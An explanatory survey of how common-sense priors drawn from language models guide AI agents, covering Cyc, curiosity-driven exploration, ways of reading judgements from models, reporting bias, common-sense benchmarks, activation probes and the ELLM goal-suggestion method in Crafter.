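# Common-sense priors from language models in AI agents, and how far they transfer

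## What common sense means for an agent

A common-sense prior is the set of everyday expectations that an AI agent brings to a situation before it has any evidence from it. An agent is a system that observes an environment, chooses actions and receives the consequences. The environment may be a house, a game, a simulator or a piece of software. For most of the history of artificial intelligence, agents had almost no such expectations, and researchers who wanted to add them had to write them down one at a time. Researchers can now easily get many of these expectations from language models, which learn from text to assign a probability to each possible continuation. It is less clear how well the expectations hold outside text, or in environments that do not work the way text describes.

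A household robot told to make tea in a stranger's kitchen might have twenty possible actions at each moment, such as pulling a handle or turning a tap. If making tea takes ten right actions in a row, there are about ten trillion possible sequences, and a robot that tried them at random would wear out before it succeeded. A human visitor can make tea in five minutes because they already assume, without studying this particular kitchen, that cupboards open, that one of them probably holds the cups, and that the thing with the spout and the cord heats water and has to be filled first.

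The robot's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action based on what it observes. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect more reward, a number that scores the outcome. Here, the reward might be 1 for a cup of tea and 0 for everything else. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard formal description. An environment has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a function T that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of action a in state s, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ….

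An agent that starts with no prior knowledge must learn all of this from its own steps, and if the only reward comes at the end, it gets no feedback until it first succeeds by luck. Luketina and colleagues write that such agents usually need millions or billions of interactions, and that the resulting policies often do badly on tasks only slightly different from the training ones. They argue that people learn faster because people have "a rich set of commonsense priors about the world".

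In statistics, a prior is what one expects before seeing the evidence. A prior can be wrong, as when an agent expects a stranger's cups to be in the cupboard but she keeps them in the oven. A prior that is usually right still saves most of the search, as long as the agent gives it up when the cupboard is empty.

### What researchers mean by common sense

The oldest definition in the field is about inference. McCarthy (1960), in *Programs with Common Sense*, said a program has common sense if it deduces for itself a wide enough class of immediate consequences from what someone tells it and what it already knows. Douglas Lenat, who worked on the problem for four decades, focused more on facts. *Episodic Reasoning for Vision-Based Human Action Recognition* quotes his and his colleagues' definition of common sense as what an encyclopedia "would assume the reader knew without being told", such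 as the fact that an object can't be in two places at once. Gunning (2018), writing at DARPA, the US military's research agency, based the definition on agreement. His *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* uses Wikipedia's definition of common sense as the ability to perceive, understand and judge what nearly everyone can.

A kitchen robot's common sense can involve facts, inferences and conventions. It is a fact that a full kettle is heavy. A robot that learns the kettle is full, and therefore does not try to lift it with one finger, has made an inference. Whether milk belongs in tea is a matter of convention, which can differ between neighbouring countries.

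In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026) measured how far people agree on common sense. They had 2,046 people judge 4,407 statements, with about 23 people per statement, and asked each person whether they agreed and whether they thought most others would. Only 12 of 21 people agreed that "eighty percent of success is showing up". Each person or language model was scored on siding with the majority and on predicting it, and the final score was the geometric mean of the two. The best of 35 language models reached 82.3%, and more than two thirds of the models fell below the median person. Most of those models are several generations old, so the ranking is a poor guide to current ones. The disagreement among people matters more, because it means that a test with one right answer per question partly measures agreement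 with whoever wrote the answers. For an agent, this is presumably a bigger problem with social norms, such as what a guest may touch, than with physical facts, such as water running downhill, because people disagree more about the norms.

Brachman and Levesque (2021), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, define common sense as the ability to use ordinary, experience-based knowledge effectively to pursue ordinary, practical goals. Someone who tells a colleague to use common sense wants the colleague to act differently, not recite a fact. Brachman and Levesque also observe that people follow routines for most of the day and use common sense when something unusual happens. Their definition fits an agent best, and it sets a harder test than a quiz because the agent's knowledge has to change what it does next.

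### From hand-written rules to language models

McCarthy proposed a program called the Advice Taker at a conference in Teddington, England, in December 1958. His example was a man at his desk at home who wants to be at the airport. The program would be given sixteen premises in formal logic, including that the car is at home, that one can walk around a home and drive around a county, and that whoever goes to a place is then at that place. From these it would deduce that the man should walk to his car. McCarthy wanted the machine to derive particular facts from general rules. Without such rules, a county with n known places would need n(n−1)/2 separate sentences to state which pairs one can drive between, and no person memorizes all of those.

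In the discussion afterwards, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said that McCarthy's paper belonged in the Journal of Half-Baked Ideas. He asked whether a taxi might be cheaper and when the man had to be at the airport. His most lasting objection was that a machine with many millions of facts in memory must find the few that bear on the problem, which McCarthy had left for another paper. McCarthy replied that the conceptual difficulties already arose in the toy example and that whoever solved them there could easily add complexity, but nobody has succeeded with that approach.

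The longest attempt to write common sense down as rules was Cyc, which Lenat began in 1984. His team wrote the rules by hand, and Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives examples: nobody eats while asleep; you can usually see other people's noses but not their hearts; half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Textbooks and encyclopedias, even those for children, omit such facts because stating them would confuse or insult the reader. Lenat reasoned that a machine learns new facts close to those it already has, so people had to enter about a million rules before it could learn the rest by reading. By 1995 the team had done this, which took a person-century of work. Exceptions were a constant problem. The rule about noses and hearts fails during heart surgery, for example, so Cyc treats each rule as true only by default and within a stated context.

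Cyc never reached the point of learning on its own. According to Yuxi Liu's history of the project, quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), it eventually took about $200 million and 2,000 person-years to produce about 30 million assertions. Gunning mainly blames brittleness, because Cyc represents concepts as symbols with exact boundaries, which don't quite match human ideas or the questions people type. Brachman and Levesque instead fault the lack of goals in systems of this kind. They liken them to calculators for facts, where a user enters axioms and a question but the system has no access to the user's goal or reason for asking. On their view, another ten million rules would not have helped, because Cyc was not pursuing any goal of its own.

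Other projects looked for cheaper labour. OpenMind and ConceptNet gathered statements from the public over the Web, and ConceptNet stores them as short relations, for example that people use a cake tin to make cakes. NELL, a program that began reading the Web around the clock in January 2010, had collected 120 million beliefs by 2018. Gunning's example is that the Maple Leafs won the Stanley Cup, which would not help an agent use a kettle. He judged that NELL's shallow representations allowed little beyond looking up answers.

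Language models removed the need for anyone to write the rules or fill in the forms. A model that must continue the phrase "a key is used for" has to learn something about keys, and Luketina and colleagues suggested in 2019 that agents could use such knowledge. But this knowledge is less reliable. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) complained that training makes a language model's output plausible without making it correct. They proposed joining such models to a system like Cyc, which can show each step of an argument and where each rule came from. An agent can often tolerate unreliable knowledge. If it guesses wrong about where the cups are, it only opens the wrong door, though a wrong guess about which wire is live may do much more harm.

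### The three parts of the prior

An agent's common-sense prior can be divided into three parts. The dynamics prior covers what will happen after an action. For example, if the robot switches on a full kettle, the water gets hot. Formally, this is a guess about T. The affordance prior covers which actions an object or situation allows. The robot can fill and pour from a kettle but not a worktop, so this prior narrows the set A, which would otherwise include every action in every situation. The value prior covers which goals, states or actions are good, useful or promising. A full kettle, unlike a full sink, is a step towards tea. This is a guess about R and about later rewards.

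McCarthy's premises already fall into these groups. His rules for walking and driving establish what the man "can" do, another rule gives his location once he "did" go, and one premise records what he "wants". The difference is that McCarthy expected a person to type in what the man wants.

An agent may have one part of common sense right and another wrong. In a fantasy game where fire heals, it may know that it can walk into a flame but be wrong about the result. A robot may know that a knife cuts cable but not that cutting the cable is a bad plan. The mistakes also differ in how quickly they are found. A single step into the fire corrects the dynamics prior, while a bad judgement of value may go unnoticed until the end of a long task, when the agent receives no reward and any of a hundred earlier choices could be the cause.

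### Why novelty is a poor guide

Researchers in reinforcement learning had a way to cope with rare rewards that needed no common sense, which was to reward the agent for encountering something new. This is called an intrinsic reward because it comes from the training method rather than the task. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) used a common form of it. A network predicts the features φ of the next observation from the current observation and the action, and the agent's reward is −log p(φ(xₜ₊₁) | xₜ, aₜ), which is large when the prediction is poor. In practice, the study used the squared error of the prediction.

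Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments with prediction error as the only reward. With one choice of features, the agents outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, for example, each brick that disappears makes the wall harder to predict, so the agent is rewarded for breaking bricks. Losing the last life brings little reward, because it returns the agent to an opening screen it has seen many times. The researchers suspect this works partly because designers arrange games so that seeking new things leads to progress. Kitchens aren't designed that way, so an agent that seeks novelty in one may not do anything useful.

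The same experiments included a maze of nine rooms with a reward only in the last. An agent without curiosity never found the goal, while agents with curiosity typically learned to reach it every time. When the experimenters added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel, the curious agents learned drastically more slowly, although some still reached the goal in long runs.

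This is the noisy-television problem. An agent rewarded for its own prediction errors can keep earning reward from the television because it never learns to predict what comes next. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes the problem as a confusion of two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance and shrinks with experience, while aleatoric uncertainty belongs to the environment and remains however much the agent sees. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the problem and the method of rewarding prediction errors to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work of 1991. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reproduces the problem on a grid of 30 by 30 cells, half of them predictable and half showing 200 fresh coin flips on every visit. No predictor can bring its average error on the coin flips below about 7.07. With the first version of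 Schmidhuber's reward, the agent's world model, its representation of how the environment responds to actions, had learned almost nothing about the predictable half after 35,000 steps, and its error there was still 7.11.

Schmidhuber's own fix was to reward improvement in prediction instead of the error itself, which works in principle but takes a lot of computation. Another fix restricts the prediction to features that the agent can influence, but it fails once the agent holds the remote control. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), the agent predicts the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network on the current observation. The observation fully determines that output, so the error should stay high only for observations unlike earlier ones. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a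 game in which hundreds of steps can separate one reward from the next.

Yet *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a case where even an improved novelty bonus fails. A bonus that keeps an agent from getting stuck in front of a television flipping among a few preset pictures could still hold it forever in front of one that shows an endless series of new ones. Every picture really is new, so the agent is not confused by noise, but the pictures are worthless. Similarly, a robot that repeatedly empties a bag of rice onto the kitchen floor and sweeps it up will never see the same pattern twice, so no measure of novelty gives it a reason to stop. That reason comes from the value prior, which methods such as ELLM try to supply by rewarding an agent for reaching goals that a language model suggests.

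### What counts as transfer

Transfer means using knowledge gained in one environment in another, and it is measured by how much better or faster an agent performs than it would without that knowledge. A robot that makes tea in a new kitchen has shown transfer only if a robot without the earlier knowledge does worse. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained curious agents on one level of *Super Mario Bros.*, moved them to another, and compared them with agents that started there from scratch. The earlier training gave a strong advantage on a level with the same daytime colours. The advantage was weaker on a harder level set at night, although a child would hardly have noticed the change in colours. Agents with random visual features had no advantage on the night level.

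A language model's prior comes from text, so the simplest test of how far it transfers is to put the agent in an environment that isn't presented as text. In a kitchen, for example, the agent might see camera images and act by moving a gripper. It may rightly expect cups to be in cupboards but be unable to use that expectation, because nothing connects the word "cupboard" to the brown rectangle on the left of the image. If the agent fails, the problem may therefore be this missing connection rather than the prior.

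Another test keeps the medium but changes the names or the rules. An experimenter can give the kettle a made-up name while it still boils water, which shows how much the prior depends on vocabulary. Keeping the name but making the kettle freeze water tests whether the agent can drop an expectation that is no longer true. People also rely on familiar cues, and they take much longer to finish a simple video game when its ladders and keys are disguised.

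The hardest test removes familiar content altogether and leaves, say, coloured tiles that shift when the agent presses a button. Knowledge about everyday objects such as kettles doesn't apply there, but some very general expectations might. Gunning lists candidates from research on infants: objects hold together, they move along continuous paths, and they move only when something touches them. Children show surprise at violations of such principles before they can speak, but a game designer can break all of them.

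## How a language model holds everyday judgements and how they are read out

An agent can use a language model's knowledge of everyday objects such as kettles and cupboards only if the agent's designer can turn that knowledge into a number or a choice. The knowledge is spread over billions of numerical weights rather than stored as a list of facts to look up, and two reasonable ways of querying the model can give opposite answers.

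### What a model learns by predicting text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and incurs a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose the text runs "She dropped the cup on the tiles and went to fetch the", and the next word is "broom". A model that gave "broom" a probability of 0.02 incurs a penalty of 3.9, while one that gave it 0.2 incurs 1.6. The example involves all three parts of the common-sense prior, which are dynamics (cups break on tiles), affordances (brooms gather up pieces) and values (people dislike shards underfoot). The sentence doesn't mention these regularities, but a model that encodes them predicts it better, so training favours them.

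Training a language model to predict text also encourages it to represent what people want and feel. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) point out that a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character in a story makes different choices from a calm one. A model that represents these states can better predict what such people write and do next.

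Rare facts get much less of this training. Nottingham, Pyla and colleagues (2022) argue in *Learning to Query Internet Text for Informing Reinforcement Learning Agents* that a model's common sense is limited to what its training text repeated often. In the dungeon game *NetHack*, eating certain dead monsters protects the player from fire or poison, and they had their agent look up such details in the game's wiki.

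Developers then train most models further on human preferences. Typically, people compare two answers to the same request, and training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. This changes the model's judgements of what is good. Before this stage, a model's continuation of "If you find a wallet, the best thing to do is" draws on all kinds of writing, including jokes and crime novels. Afterwards, it mostly reflects what the raters approved of. The training probably also makes the model's probabilities harder to read as degrees of belief. Nguyen and colleagues found that many models gave "yes" a probability close to 0 or 1 even on statements that divide people, and they think preference training is the likely cause.

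### Five ways to read out a judgement

In February 2026 a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They have to drive, because the car must be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking.

The most direct way to read out a judgement is to measure the probability of a continuation. Li, Zhang and colleagues asked whether to walk or drive, with the distance set at 100 metres. They added the word "Final:" after the question and computed s = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE), so a positive score favours walking. They tested seven models with six phrasings each. Six models favoured walking on every phrasing, with mean scores from 2.2 to 13.8. A score of 2.2 means walking is about nine times as probable as driving, and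 13.8 means it is about a million times as probable. The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving, with a mean of −2.4. Longer descriptions are harder to compare this way because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a long description usually scores lower than a short one whatever it describes.

A yes/no query covers one option at a time, such as "Should I drive to the car wash?" The score comes from comparing the probabilities that the model's answer starts with "yes" or "no". Nguyen and colleagues used this form for their 4,407 statements, discarding all other tokens and rescaling the two probabilities to add up to one. If a model gave "yes" 0.12 and "no" 0.28, the score for driving would be 0.12/0.40, or 0.30. Other pairs of words work too. *LAMPP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-3 judge whether a given room has a given object by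 comparing the probabilities of "plausible" and "implausible". An agent looking for a television could then start with the most likely room.

In a forced choice, researchers put two options in the prompt, labelled A and B, and record which letter the model chooses. A model may favour the first option, so careful studies vary the order. Many such choices can be combined into a ranking. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 all 4,032 ordered pairs of 64 activities and used its choices to calculate an Elo score for each activity, the kind of rating used for chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

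In free generation, the model writes an ordinary answer, which is difficult to score. The answer may reach the missing fact about the car before it recommends anything, which a single-word read-out doesn't allow. Li, Zhang and colleagues used another language model as a grader, and it agreed with two human annotators on 89.7% of 300 responses. But when the grader was given a hidden requirement like the one in the car wash question, it marked nearly every correct answer wrong in cases where the requirement did not apply.

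The last method compares embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar content get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them, a·b/(|a||b|), which is 1 when they point the same way. For example, one could compare the embedding of the goal "my car is clean" with those of "I drove to the car wash" and "I walked to the car wash". This is fast because a program can embed each text once and then compare thousands of pairs. But the two descriptions differ by only one word, so their scores will probably be close, and the cosine doesn't measure whether either plan works.

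### How wording changes the answer

The text around a question can affect a model's answer as much as the question itself. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) put the car wash question to Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a short set of instructions for structured reasoning, and the model passed all 20 trials, and 100 further ones, by recommending driving. When the same instructions were inside a longer prompt of the kind companies use in products, it passed 6 of 20 trials, and inside another such prompt it passed none. An agent's harness, the software that gives the model its observations and history, usually puts every question inside a long prompt, so a judgement checked in isolation may not hold in the agent.

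To see what goes wrong, Li, Zhang and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the scores with those for a coffee shop, where the distance ought to decide. In all seven models, the car wash score followed a curve of the same shape as the coffee shop score, lowered by a roughly constant amount. The six failing models switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, although the need for the car should favour driving at every distance. So the models treated that need as one consideration to add to the distance, not as one that settled the matter. GPT-OSS-120B answered correctly only because it had little preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

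Rephrasing a yes/no question can also reverse a model's verdict on the same physical action. In *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, this happened because most models tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, which people did not. To find the cause of this tendency, Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials on ten frontier models, varying whether the question asked about approving or opposing, which answer came first and what the answers were called. The largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the answer word and its position. Several of the newest models showed almost no bias when Huang only flipped the question, but the full set of variations still revealed a bias towards one verdict.

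Huang got steadier results by letting the models state their decisions in free text and having a separate model transcribe them. Two families of transcribing models agreed on 99.3% of the transcriptions they both scored, and the results had a median correlation of 0.87 with an independent graded scale. This method takes a lot of computation for an agent that makes thousands of queries. Asking the question in both directions and averaging the answers takes less, but is only a partial remedy.

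### Reporting bias

Writers leave out what readers already know, which is why Lenat's team had to type in facts that no encyclopedia contains. This causes reporting bias, meaning that how often text mentions something does not reliably show how often it happens. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that "people murder" is a more likely phrase than "people breathe". *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) notes that news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may be more common. In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice explained such omissions by a rule of cooperative conversation, that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more.

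The colour of bananas became the standard test of what language models learn about everyday objects from text. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) reports that "green banana" is much more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books, and RoBERTa, a small language model, ranked green as the usual colour. CoDa, a benchmark built earlier for such questions, contains people's colour judgements for 521 objects. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that text gives a colour less often for objects that have only one typical colour, so the most obvious facts are the hardest to learn from word counts.

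Larger models largely overcame this. On CoDa's single-colour objects, counting phrases in books gives the right colour 43.9% of the time, and the best small model did no better. The largest GPT-3 model reached 82.3% after seeing five examples. Liu and colleagues examined ten errors by another large model and found only one clear mistake. The others seemed to come from ambiguous questions or how the dataset was made. CoDa is therefore mainly of historical interest. The researchers suggest that large models may learn from longer passages, or from words such as "most" that mark a colour as usual.

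Other omissions are harder to make up for. Kamath and colleagues observe that nobody captions a photo of a boy throwing a ball by saying that the ball will then fall, although an agent's dynamics prior depends on such facts. They estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a web-scale collection of images and text, describe where things are in relation to each other. Open models trained on such data scored on average 54 points below people on questions about space, time, counting and negation. Neither more data nor larger models closed the gap, but giving caption writers better instructions helped. These were older models that combine images with text, so the result doesn't show that current text models lack this knowledge, but a robot with a camera may depend on a model trained on similar captions.

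Reporting bias also affects some judgements more than others. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) explains that text hardly ever describes impossible events, so models correctly give them low probability. But people write about unlikely events at length, which makes sentence probability a less reliable guide to how often they happen. An agent that relies on it should be better at judging whether a kettle can talk than whether it is likely to leak.

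### Four meanings of "good"

Suppose an agent in a kitchen asks a language model whether it would be good to light a candle. The model may favour lighting it because candles are common in text about dinners, because people approve of them, or because a candle would help the agent reach its goal, such as finding the fuse box when the power is out. The answer may also follow the habits of adventure games, in which a candle in a drawer usually means that there is a dark cellar to explore. The agent mostly needs to know whether the candle is useful, but the other three reasons can be mistaken for usefulness.

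A model can also mix what is usual with what people approve of. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, asked GPT-4 how many hours of television a person watches in a day. With randomness switched off, it gave 3.5 as the average and 2 as the ideal, but when asked for the first number that came to mind, it answered 2.5. For 24 of 36 such quantities, the answer was on the ideal side of the average. Some answers were nonsense, such as 3.7 calories a day, so the count is weak evidence.

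A test with an invented hobby, "glubbing", is more convincing. The researchers gave GPT-4 the weekly hours of a hundred people, with a grade for each. In some versions more hours earned better grades, and in others fewer hours did. GPT-4 reported the average accurately, but its spontaneous guesses shifted towards the hours with better grades. If a designer asks such a model what usually happens, the answer may partly reflect what ought to happen.

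In the car wash question, approval and usefulness conflict. Walking a short distance is generally sensible, and one recorded answer recommended it as faster and more convenient. Its only fault here is that it doesn't help get the car clean. It is therefore safer to ask whether an action brings the car closer to being clean than to ask whether the action is good.

Stories and games cause a different problem, because the expectations a model learns from them are sometimes right. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Web has countless pages about fictional worlds. An agent in a fantasy game benefits from expecting a candle to matter, but in a real kitchen the same expectation wastes time and may start a fire. The prompt therefore has to make clear which kind of world the agent is in.

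### How well models do on tests of common sense

Nguyen and colleagues cite audits in which relabelling contradicted up to a quarter of the answers in common-sense benchmarks. They also tested whether a model's probability of "yes" can stand in for the share of people who agree. They scored each statement by how widely people share it and know that others share it, then did the same for a population simulated from the model's probabilities. Scores from two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.60. The best model's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.43, GPT-3.5's at 0.33, and the later GPT-4o's at 0.13. At least among these older models, a more capable model was not always a better guide to how far people agree.

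More recent tests measure whether a model applies what it knows. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduced SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 requests that look like planning problems but are impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. A model passes if it points out the impossibility and doesn't supply a plan anyway. Of the twelve models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%, and eight scored below 30%. The top two models date from April 2026, so newer ones may do better. Because the researchers rewrote items that a strong model solved too easily and selected those that made it fail, the scores don't show how often such failures occur in everyday use.

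The models mostly had the relevant knowledge. Wu and colleagues took cases in which four of the models had noticed the impossibility but complied anyway, and asked about the fact without the planning problem. More than 90% of the answers were correct.

*The Model Says Walk* includes a test called CORE-100, with 100 scenarios in two versions that differ by a word or two. In one, the item changes from a couch, which is too heavy to carry, to a lamp. A model should change its answer along with the item. Human raters decided which scenarios to include before any model saw them. Four of the models took both tests:

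| Model | SaliTrap: impossible request avoided | CORE-100: requirement respected when it applies | CORE-100: requirement applied when it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.2% | 92% | 31% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 23.8% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.4% | 99% | 12% |
| Human raters | – | 96% | 10% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked tenth of twelve models on SaliTrap but first of ten on CORE-100, where it told the two versions apart about as well as the raters did. The answer format probably explains much of the difference in rank. On CORE-100 the model chooses A or B, while on SaliTrap it must turn down a request that invites calculation. All ten models on CORE-100 also applied a requirement needlessly more often than they missed one, a pattern that a test made up only of trick questions would not show.

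Wu and colleagues raised SaliTrap scores substantially by prompting models to check first whether a task is feasible. But every SaliTrap request is impossible, so a model that became suspicious of every request would also score higher. Li, Zhang and colleagues found a prompt that raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on questions with a hidden requirement, but it did not make the model better at telling when a requirement applies. An agent with such a prompt might avoid some bad plans but also refuse good ones.

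### Judgements inside the network

Researchers can also look for a judgement in a model's activations, the numbers the network computes for each token at each layer. Lepori and colleagues fed models pairs of sentences about events such as chilling a drink with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or yesterday (inconceivable). They subtracted the activations for one category from those for another and averaged the differences over many pairs to get a direction v. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's activations had the larger dot product with v. In models with at least two billion parameters, this worked as well as or better than comparing the sentences' probabilities. Probability may be too coarse for this task, since people in *Shades of Zero* (2025) rated impossible and inconceivable events as about equally unlikely, although they could tell them apart.

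Value judgements seem to have directions of this kind too. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks and used its choices to calculate a utility for each task. They fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum w·x + b of the activations x, to predict the utilities. The probe's predictions for new tasks had a correlation of 0.87 with their utilities. To test whether the direction w affects choices, they added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other, a technique called steering. The model chose the first task about 1% or 99% of the time, depending on the sign of the steering. Steering with a random direction had no effect.

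The same probe shows why similarity of embeddings is a limited guide to value. It normally rated harmless tasks above harmful ones, but when a prompt told the model to play an evil character, the order reversed, as expected from the character's preferences. When the researchers trained a probe on text embeddings of the same conversations, its order did not reverse. The embeddings still represented the tasks, but evidently not how the character valued them. The reversal in the first probe also means that a value an agent reads from activations belongs to whatever role the prompt has set up.

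Sofroniew and colleagues found something similar for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Activities tended to have higher Elo scores when reading about them produced stronger activation along a "blissful" direction in the model, with a correlation of 0.71. For "hostile" the correlation was −0.74. Steering with "blissful" raised activities' scores by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303.

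*Negative Before Positive* (2026) raises the possibility that a model is only detecting a topic, since the word "rejected" alone could produce the same signal. Sofroniew and colleagues had partly addressed this by changing only the dose in a sentence about taking a painkiller, which changed the emotion signals. *Negative Before Positive* kept the topic fixed and reversed the outcome, and the internal signal changed sign significantly more often than chance. Both results suggest that the model represents whether an outcome is good or bad, rather than only detecting the topic.

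It is less clear how much of this comes from predicting text and how much from preference training. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) found that pretrained models already encode information about which answers people prefer. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg, 2026) tested whether such information affects choices. Berg used steering to attach a positive or negative activation pattern to one of two meaningless "zones", then switched the steering off and let the model choose a zone. The hidden pattern hardly affected the choices of a model without preference training, and the effect emerged during that training. A model may therefore encode what people prefer before its choices reflect it, so a designer using a model that has only been pretrained might learn more from probing its activations than from asking it to choose.

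## Rewarding the agent for sensible goals

Designers can use a language model's judgements to train an agent. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) does this with a simple method called ELLM (Exploring with LLMs). A language model receives a description of the agent's situation and suggests goals, and the agent earns an intrinsic reward when it reaches one. The agent trains this way before it has a task, so that it already has some useful skills when it is given one. The language model mainly contributes a value prior. It may suggest chopping down a tree, but the agent has to learn by trial and error how to get to the tree and chop it.

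### What makes a goal worth suggesting

Du and colleagues say an agent's goals should be diverse, sensible and feasible in context. Diversity helps because nobody knows the later task yet, and an agent that has practised many things is more likely to have practised something similar. Requiring sensible goals rules out drinking a tree, which is impossible, and walking into lava, which is a bad idea. Requiring feasible ones means that chopping a tree is a good goal only when a tree is in view.

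A novelty bonus encourages an agent to try diverse things but doesn't stop it from walking into lava. A programmer could list sensible goals by hand, but every environment would need a new list. Du and colleagues expected a language model to suggest goals that were diverse, sensible and suited to the situation without such a list, because its training text covers trees and lava and its suggestions change with the description in the prompt.

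### One step of training

Du and colleagues mainly tested their method in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. The game has 22 achievements, such as placing a table or collecting a diamond, and many of them depend on earlier ones. In the original game, a single "do" action eats a plant or attacks a zombie, depending on which the player is facing. Du and colleagues replaced it with combinations of a verb and a noun, which raised the number of actions from 17 to 260 and allowed nonsensical ones, such as trying to drink a skeleton. Common sense can rule out such actions, but including them also favours any method that can recognise them as nonsense.

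At each step, a program called the state captioner lists in words what the agent can see, what it carries and whether it is, say, hungry. Codex, a language model from OpenAI, receives this text with a list of verbs and two worked examples, and answers the question "What do you do?" with several suggestions. ELLM drops those that the agent has already achieved in the same episode, meaning the same play-through. The agent then acts, and a transition captioner describes what it did, for example "chop tree". Finally, a small language model turns the caption and the goals into embeddings, and the reward depends on how similar they are:

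r = maxᵢ Δ(c, gᵢ) if this maximum is greater than T, and r = 0 otherwise.

Here c is the caption, g₁ to gₖ are the remaining suggestions, Δ is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, and T is a threshold that the designer sets.

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose that T is 0.9 and that each embedding has two numbers, though real ones have hundreds. The model has suggested "cut down tree", with the embedding (4, 3), and "drink water", with the embedding (4, −3). The agent chops a tree, and the caption "chop tree" has the embedding (3, 4). Each embedding has length 5, so the similarity to "cut down tree" is (3×4 + 4×3)/(5×5), or 0.96, and the similarity to "drink water" is (3×4 − 4×3)/(5×5), or 0. The larger similarity is above T, so the agent earns a reward of 0.96. If the agent had walked left instead, and "move left" had the embedding (0, 5), the similarities would have been 0.6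 and −0.6, and it would have earned nothing.

In the next step, ELLM drops the goal "cut down tree", so cutting down a second tree earns no reward until a new episode begins. When Du and colleagues removed this rule, the agent kept repeating a small set of easy goals.

Querying a large model at every step is slow. Du and colleagues estimated that the queries for a run of five million steps would take 27 hours and cost thousands of dollars, so they stored and reused the answers. ELLM also needs both captioners. In most experiments these used the simulator's internal data, though a captioner trained on human descriptions worked reasonably well.

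### Results in Crafter

Du and colleagues sorted the suggested goals, and the goals that earned the agent a reward, into four kinds:

| Kind of goal | Examples | Share of suggestions | Share of rewarded goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | chop tree, place plant | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Against common sense | mine grass, make diamond | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Out of context | make a crafting table without wood | 13.6% | 1.1% |
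| Impossible in the game | make path, place lava | 5.0% | 0% |

Many of the impossible goals, such as building a house, were sensible ideas that Crafter happens not to support.

Agents trained with ELLM learned to unlock about 6 achievements per episode, while agents that sought novelty stayed below 3. An oracle agent, which earned exact rewards for all the sensible goals that fitted its situation, reached 9. Another agent had the same exact rewards and the same once-per-episode rule but was also rewarded for nonsense such as drinking a tree, and it stayed below 3. Leaving out the senseless goals therefore more than tripled the number of achievements, in a game to which Du and colleagues had added a lot of nonsense. ELLM achieved about half of that gain.

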